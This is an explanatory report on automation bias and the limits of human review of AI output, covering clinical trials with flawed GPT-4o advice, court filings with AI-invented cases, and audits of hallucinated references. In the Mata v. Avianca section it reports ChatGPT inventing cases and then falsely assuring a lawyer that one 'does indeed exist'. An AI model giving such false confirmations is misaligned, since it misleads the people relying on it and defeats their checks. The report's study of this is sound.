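Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 in the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

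Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

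These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also got sound advice on three cases. If they did as well on those as the first group, the entire unadjusted 11.6-point gap came from the other three, where they must have scored about 23 points lower. The averages also understate the effect because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

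So the course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped them, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial also cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none, because both groups received AI advice. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, Qazi describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT's error-free advice.

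An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did compare AI with no AI. In this trial of 60 physicians, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points. Qazi's abstract attributes the gain to the training. But the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), specified at least ten hours of training for every participant, so the groups differed only in their access to ChatGPT. Since this gain is larger than the 14-point loss, physicians may be better off with an AI that is wrong half the time than with none. That is only a guess, though, because the two trials used different cases and participants.

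The training may explain why these physicians gained so much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that offered no such course, in which 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. But the trials also used different cases, participants and model versions. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and give both groups the same flawed advice. Qazi's group has instead gone on to test on-screen cues, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

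### Automation bias or lack of knowledge?

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a machine may not know enough to reject it. The doctor may also have automation bias, which means giving too much weight to the machine's suggestion in a case they could have got right alone. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to test clinicians without the suggestion.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied 13 family doctors in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced diagnoses in every consultation, but only some of the doctors could see them. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who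 could not. Much of the apparent deference was therefore probably the doctor and the assistant making the same mistake on a hard case, and the remaining 17 points could be chance. The study's main result was that the assistant helped doctors include the right diagnosis in their top three (74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without it). This result calls for some caution because the author affiliations include the assistant's manufacturer.

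In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen, and on average their estimates were more accurate. The researchers also looked at whether each estimate fell above or below 25%. Out of 560 estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of that line 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong.

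Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7% (38/560). The denominator includes images that the AI got right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion was higher than 7%. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image.

One cause of such switches is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure or idea one has already seen. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 ≈ 29%, on the other side of the line. Moving towards a good adviser's estimate is sensible and probably explains why the AI helped on average. But the AI's estimates still influenced the experts when they were poor, though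 less strongly. A draft message may anchor its reader more strongly than a number does, because it already sets the topic of the reply. A physician reading advice on stomach viruses will probably check whether the advice is sound, but may never ask whether the child has a stomach virus.

People who have a plausible answer also have less reason to look for evidence against it, and may discount such evidence when they see it. Khusainov (2026) reported for the Russian site Medical Insider on two online experiments in which Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked 223 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI labelled each patient as more or less likely to respond. The doctors could not judge the drug or the labels from medical knowledge, but they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following wrong labels that these results contradicted,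 and in one experiment they did not notice that the drug had no effect.

Time pressure makes this checking harder. The pathology experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. They made 19 wrong switches in each condition, but their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

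Part of automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the physicians' accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

### How much experience protects

Two experiments in breast imaging compared clinicians at different stages of their careers. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents 15 written cases,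 each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either correct or badly wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated the mammogram correctly and how often the residents chose the right next step.

| Participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
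| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but very experienced radiologists still lost 37 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong, while advanced residents lost almost nothing. Greater skill is unlikely to explain the difference, because the residents were still in training. Their task probably made the AI's errors easier to see. The cases described the imaging findings in words, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew what the findings meant could see that the estimate did not fit. Advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret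 the image itself, and a different opinion is easier to believe in that task. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the residents' AI was wrong about half the time.

Each group had only ten residents, so the advanced residents' near-perfect resistance may not hold up in a larger study. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* found that experience had inconsistent effects across 45 studies of AI decision support in medicine.

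Clinicians may trust a wrong AI recommendation less and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine physicians each accept or reject 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They also rejected 16% of the correct ones. The researchers recruited participants through an online panel without verifying their credentials, and most nurses do not make diagnoses in their work.

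### Where experts do well

Radiologists whose only task was to find errors caught a far larger share than Biro's physicians, who caught about a third while trying to answer patients. Gertz and colleagues put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions into radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of these errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. A proofreader can spot many such slips by comparing one part of a report with another, but the most serious errors given to Biro's physicians required them to reconsider the diagnosis. Automation bias tends to grow as an output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

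Experts also benefit when the AI is good at the task. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026), radiologists changed their diagnosis in 25.6% of cases after seeing the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 81% of those changes were correct. Another 72.4% of diagnoses were right both before and after. If every wrong change replaced a correct diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 77% to 93%. Following the AI helped the pathology experts less often, as only 29 of their 67 switches towards it (43%) were correct.

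An expert using AI often does better than the expert alone, but it is harder for the pair to beat the AI alone as well. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people, AI, and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average they did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* The gap was larger in decision-making tasks. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium*.

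The hit rate and false alarm rate help explain why. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the expert rejects a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. If the expert replaces every rejected wrong answer with the right one, the pair beats the AI alone only when

(1 − a)h > af.

Choudhury's participants caught 50% of the AI's errors (h) and wrongly rejected 16% of its correct answers (f). At those rates, reviewers would improve the accuracy of an AI that is right less than about 75% of the time and reduce the accuracy of a better one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors must wrongly reject fewer than 2.6% of its correct answers to improve accuracy. Specialists may manage this in their own field, where they can recognise a correct answer as reliably as a wrong one. Generalists reviewing a strong model will find it much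 harder.

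## Does a professional duty to check keep fabrications out?

The clinicians in those experiments risked little by missing an error, but lawyers can be punished for missing one. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports its arguments or there is a serious case for changing the law. Judges can fine people who break the rule. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to look for mistakes, and they can check whether a cited case exists in about a minute. If a duty to check keeps fabricated sources out anywhere, it should do so in court filings. It probably does stop many, but courts around the world have now dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which it did not.

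### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan explained how invented cases reached him and why nobody withdrew them. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to show that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

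Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy extended the deadline. He then asked for supporting cases, and then for more, and ChatGPT made them up.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief without reading it to Schwartz, who read it but did not withdraw anything.

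Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying that he was on vacation. On April 25 he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Even a quick reading should have raised suspicion. The main excerpt, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a suit over the death of George Varghese and turns into one by Anish Varghese, who could not board an overbooked flight.

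Schwartz had also searched for the full *Varghese* decision and found nothing. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and "just never thought it could be made up". So he did check whether the case existed and got the right result, but he attributed that result to other causes.

At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. The reply was worthless as evidence, because a model that can invent a case can also invent a confirmation. But it may not have misled him. His May affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing. In June he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. Castel took the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

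The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a joint $5,000 penalty and write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author. Castel added that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

### Why later checks failed

Newspapers around the world covered *Mata*, so lawyers who cite invented cases today can rarely plead ignorance as Schwartz did, but some have other misunderstandings. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* describes a 2026 dispute over a fire-damaged house in California. Jacquelene Robinson, an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm, used an AI tool called Irys. She wrongly thought that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. Eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, as well as wrong case titles and quotations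 that were not in the cases cited.

The homeowner's lawyers found the errors. Robinson's lead counsel, Kenneth Katel, told the court that he had not known she was using AI but accepted full responsibility. A lawyer who takes the duty seriously can still break it this way, because someone who believes software has checked the citations sees no need to recheck them. Sellers may encourage this belief. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that his team had found a couple of companies overstating their guarantees of hallucination-free citations.

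In a Nevada case, lawyers did not fix their errors even after their opponents listed them in detail. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, represented a woman suing several brothels. Its local lawyer, Jason Guinasso, used AI to write a motion that contained hallucinations. He and NCOSE's lawyer both later said that NCOSE's team, six lawyers at the time, was supposed to double-check his citations. The defendant's reply pointed out the false citations at length, but the NCOSE lawyers did not read it. The amended motion they eventually filed still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and cited a real case, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address.

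Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) says in its headline that the corrected brief had "more fake cases". The judge's order, which Mike Masnick quotes at length in the article, mentions only one nonexistent case in that brief. The judge also wrote that the amended motion "still" contained these errors, so they were probably left over from the first version. The errors mattered because a significant part of the motion rested on the two cases, and NCOSE's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support the point. The judge ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

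Adding more reviewers did not help there, nor did it help in an Arizona case. The law firm in that case had a four-step review process that included screening by the lead lawyer, contracted attorneys and supervision by staff attorneys. PPC Land's *Arizona court sanctions lawyer for AI generated false citations* reports that only five to seven of the 19 cases in the firm's brief existed and supported the points they were cited for.

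Written policies do not help either if nobody enforces them. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known US law firms, told a court in 2026 that it had comprehensive policies and training on AI, but that its lawyers had not followed them when preparing an emergency motion. Barago (2026) notes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* that the opposing law firm found the mistakes in the motion.

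A check can also come too early to catch fabrications. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) quotes a lawyer who researched a brief on Westlaw and then had Microsoft's Copilot fix the grammar and awkward sentences. The final brief contained hallucinated citations, although the lawyer had started from real cases. Checking the research does not prevent this, so someone has to check the text after the last AI edit.

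Some lawyers skip the check because they are in a hurry. In May 2026, a lawyer for a former US government official apologised for invented quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude under "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026).

### What the number of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these cases. It had 206 entries in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The software vendor Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed in mid-October, or about 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially strong because its court records are easier to get.

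Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found the same for US cases in a 2025 analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Rule 11 applies to these people too, but they have no licence to lose and may not be able to pay for a legal database. Much of the list therefore provides little evidence of how well professional duties work.

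Nor does it show how often filings contain fabrications. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A filing gets onto the list only if someone notices the problem, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Roughly,

listed cases = N × q × s × r,

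where N is the number of filings written with AI, q is the share that contain a fabrication, s is the share of those that someone notices, and r is the share of noticed ones that lead to a listed decision. A thousand listed cases could come from 2,000 faulty filings of which half reached the list, or from 100,000 of which 1% did. Nobody knows N, s or r, so the count can't reveal q. It also leaves out every invented case that a lawyer caught before filing, which is where the duty to check succeeds.

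The product s × r is probably well below 1. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear on Westlaw. Other errors may never produce an opinion because the lawyers withdraw the filing.

The number of new cases seems to be falling, though the recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more old decisions. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin's list grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but showed only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

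Counts for Britain depend just as much on what they include. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 cases by October, but it covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases.

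### Reports that nobody is paid to attack

In court, opposing lawyers provide a second check. They caught the errors in *Mata*, the State Farm case, the NCOSE case and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. No opposing side checks a consultant's report, so if the consultant and the client both miss an invented source, whether anyone else finds it is a matter of chance.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed fabricated sources in Deloitte's report for the Australian government. The report credited one of his colleagues with a book that he had never heard of and that was outside her field. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a tool based on GPT-4o. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, but a reader can't easily tell which of a report's conclusions depended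 on sources that never existed.

Government reports can fail in the same way. In May 2025, a US presidential commission published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not seem to exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author on one of them, but she said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

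Deloitte and the commission both had more staff and time than most people who check an AI answer. Searching for the titles would have exposed the invented works. The people who found them knew the supposed authors or were looking for mistakes.

### The case for holding someone responsible

Defenders of professional liability argue that people check when errors have consequences for them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Courts do pay attention to them. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, treated signing and filing the fabrications as the violation, so a lawyer cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software.

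Checking that cited cases exist is also cheap. Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools for comparing citations with court records. If a brief cites 20 cases, each takes a minute to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $100. If the only risk were a $5,000 penalty like the one in *Mata*, the check would be worth making whenever it lowered the chance of a penalty by more than 2 percentage points. Lawyers also risk losing clients and damaging their reputations, so an even smaller reduction would justify it.

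The same argument is weaker for checking whether the cases support the brief. If reading the relevant part of each case takes 15 minutes, the check costs $1,500 and pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a $5,000 penalty by more than 30 percentage points. Liability therefore gives lawyers a much stronger incentive to look up cases than to read them.

Misused real cases are becoming a larger part of the problem. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawyer cited a real appeals court decision for a quotation it does not contain and a ruling the court never made. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations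 but left the false legal claims in place. Someone who only searched for the case names would approve all of these citations.

It's also unclear how much penalties deter. Above the Law (2025) quotes a federal judge, Anna Manasco, who reasoned that there would be fewer cases to cite if fines and embarrassment worked. But the number of cases doesn't prove this, since many more people now use AI and there might have been far more fabrications without the fines. Repeat offences are better evidence that penalties fail to deter some lawyers. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised it would not happen again, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

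The rules also limit the penalties. When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer can avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days. A judge in New York's federal appeals circuit who acts without such a request must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. These limits protect people who made an honest mistake and encourage them to correct it, but they also make carelessness less likely to be punished.

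Fear of punishment can even make things worse once an error is in the record. Lawyers in *Mata* and *LNU v. Blanche* made false statements to the court after others questioned their citations. The Ninth Circuit found that the lawyers in *LNU* did so at every later stage, including oral argument.

Penalties can be much heavier elsewhere. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* that lawyers who cite fake cases risk contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. Yet in November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the same court. Two judges quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response shown during an internet search, so she may not have set out to use AI.

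Some courts now want opposing parties to help catch citation errors. In the Texas case *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the judge urged all parties to flag them, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. This works only if the opponents are more careful than the lawyers who made the errors. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi punished four lawyers after both sides of a dispute had filed papers with nonexistent citations, as Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* reports.

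### When the checker takes the blame

Critics have objections beyond weak deterrence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them, partly because of automation bias. He also argued that by promising a human check, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for them.

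Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under the same rule, an organization would plant errors in AI-written reports and measure how many its reviewers catch before it relied on their signatures. None of the reviews described in this section seems to have had such a test.

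In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes how a human reviewer can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. She compares human operators to the crumple zone that protects a driver in a crash, except that the operators protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and abruptly handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on the pilots' mistakes.

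Elish's description does not fit Schwartz or LoDuca well, because they had the citations in front of them and weeks of warnings, and could have settled the matter with a library visit. It fits some lawyers in other cases better. In one case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a brief contained at least eight false citations. The local lawyer had signed it without reading the case law. His New York co-counsel responded to the court's questions by firing a new lawyer in her office who had played some role in preparing the brief. The court still examined the conduct of the two lawyers who had signed it, which is one advantage of a rule that holds signers responsible.

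The objection gets stronger as errors get harder to find. A junior employee who has an hour to check a 100-page report and misses a subtly wrong summary on page 80 deserves less blame than a lawyer who cites an invented case that a free search would have exposed, especially if the employer chose both the tool and the deadline. Green's concern about vendors applies in either case. The penalties in *Mata* and the NCOSE case fell on the lawyers and their organisations, while the companies whose models produced the invented cases paid nothing.

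The EU's AI Act instead splits the duty between the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring. These duties would not cover a lawyer who drafts a brief with an ordinary chatbot, so the person who signs the brief would still carry the whole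 duty to check it.

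## Why does human review fall behind as AI output grows?

Checking takes time, even for people who take the duty seriously. A model can write in minutes what a person needs weeks to check, and organisations rarely add reviewers as fast as their AI output grows.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. A reviewer who catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones would catch 120 false claims, miss 80 and wrongly flag 490 true ones. At two minutes per claim, the review would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. Two minutes is optimistic, since the graduate students who judged single sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten.

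The table compares this case with a better model that errs half as often, and with the same better model writing twice as much.

| | 10,000 claims, 2% false | 10,000 claims, 1% false | 20,000 claims, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| False claims missed | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 490 | 495 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 11% | 11% |
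| Hours of review | 333 | 333 | 667 |
| Hours per false claim caught | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Halving the base rate of errors halves the number that get through, which is what matters most to readers. But the review becomes much less productive, because only 60 of the 555 flags are right and each error caught takes twice as long to find. A manager may reasonably ask whether the review is still worth paying for. If the organisation uses the better model to write twice as much, the same number of errors get through as before, and the review takes twice as long.

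Few organisations will find another 333 hours. Suppose the reviewer can check only K of the N claims. With base rate b and hit rate h, the number of false claims that get through is

b(N − hK).

If K stays at 10,000 while output doubles to 20,000 claims, 140 errors get through at a 1% base rate, compared with 80 at the start. To keep the number at 80, the base rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.57%, a 3.5-fold improvement that would only offset the doubling of output. The reviewer could instead spend one minute on each claim, but would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

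### Why people miss rare errors

The example assumes that the hit rate stays at 60% as errors become rarer, but research on visual search suggests it would fall. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

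*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from real work that reviewers miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists presumably knew the session was a test.

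People may miss rare targets because they answer too quickly. When "nothing here" is almost always the right answer, they give it sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that participants missed fewer targets when they could correct their last answer, so some of the misses were probably slips that people noticed a moment too late. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead. Their study had 60 participants and compared targets that appeared in 10% of trials with targets that appeared in 50%.

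The effect does not appear in every task. In the lesion search described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but they can still miss fewer in total. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 10,000 pictures would miss 350 of 5,000 common targets but only 30 of 100 rare ones. A more accurate model will therefore usually leave fewer errors in the final text even if its reviewers pay less attention, but the review will contribute less to that result.

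All of these participants were looking at images, so we can only infer that people reading AI text respond in the same way. Anthis and colleagues came close to testing this, but they measured how much people used an error-prone tool, not how many errors they caught. Biro and colleagues suspected that sound drafts make physicians less vigilant, but they could not test this because every physician saw the same mix of drafts.

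The inference seems strongest for someone who skims a report for anything that looks wrong, because skimming is much like searching a picture. Looking up every citation in a database depends less on alertness, because each lookup gives a clear result. But someone who has just looked up 100 citations and found them all may be tempted to skip the next one.

### Why reviewers' skills fade

Reviewers may also become less able to recognise an error when they do look. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument for this, mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, but then rely on people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation did because the situation is abnormal, yet operators who only watch a machine get little of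 the practice that maintains skill. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 faced this problem.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, which their successors would never get to do. Something similar could happen in a law firm. Reading hundreds of decisions on filing deadlines may teach a lawyer to sense when an unfamiliar one is odd, and a lawyer who has always started from an AI draft may not learn to do this.

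She also pointed out that when a machine decides faster or better than a person, the human monitor cannot retrace every decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This is a poor test for language models, because their false statements tend to look as acceptable as their true ones.

Bainbridge was making an argument, not reporting an experiment. It applies more to checks that depend on skills that can fade, such as deciding whether a ruling supports a brief's argument, than to searching for a case name, which takes no legal skill. Unlike watching a steady dial, reviewing drafts gives a professional some practice, although reading an answer exercises different abilities from working one out.

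### How many invented references get through

The best large-scale measurement of errors that survive human review comes from scientific papers. Yin's estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 is from an audit that Zhenyue Zhao and five other researchers posted in May 2026. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three are websites where researchers post preprints, papers that have usually not yet gone through peer review. PubMed Central is an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology.

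The team's software looked up each reference's title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1%. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles. A second lookup left 1.54% unmatched, and the software searched Google Scholar for those.

A reference without a match may still be real, because authors have always cited obscure works and occasionally garbled titles. The researchers therefore used the fairly stable unmatched rate from before 2023 as a baseline and treated only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now, the method attributes 0.4% of all references to AI, but it cannot identify which ones. The table gives the results for August 2025, the last month of data.

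| Collection | References examined | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The annual total assumes that the trends continued until December. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, where the researchers seem to have multiplied the result from their 10% sample by ten. The SSRN count looks too low for its rate. SSRN averages hundreds of thousands of references a month, and 1.91% of those would be several thousand. Either few SSRN references were available for August or one of the figures is wrong.

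The baseline method is valid only if ordinary errors stayed as common as before. If authors began citing more works that databases do not list, the method would wrongly count those references as hallucinated. Such a change is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because hallucinated references were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance.

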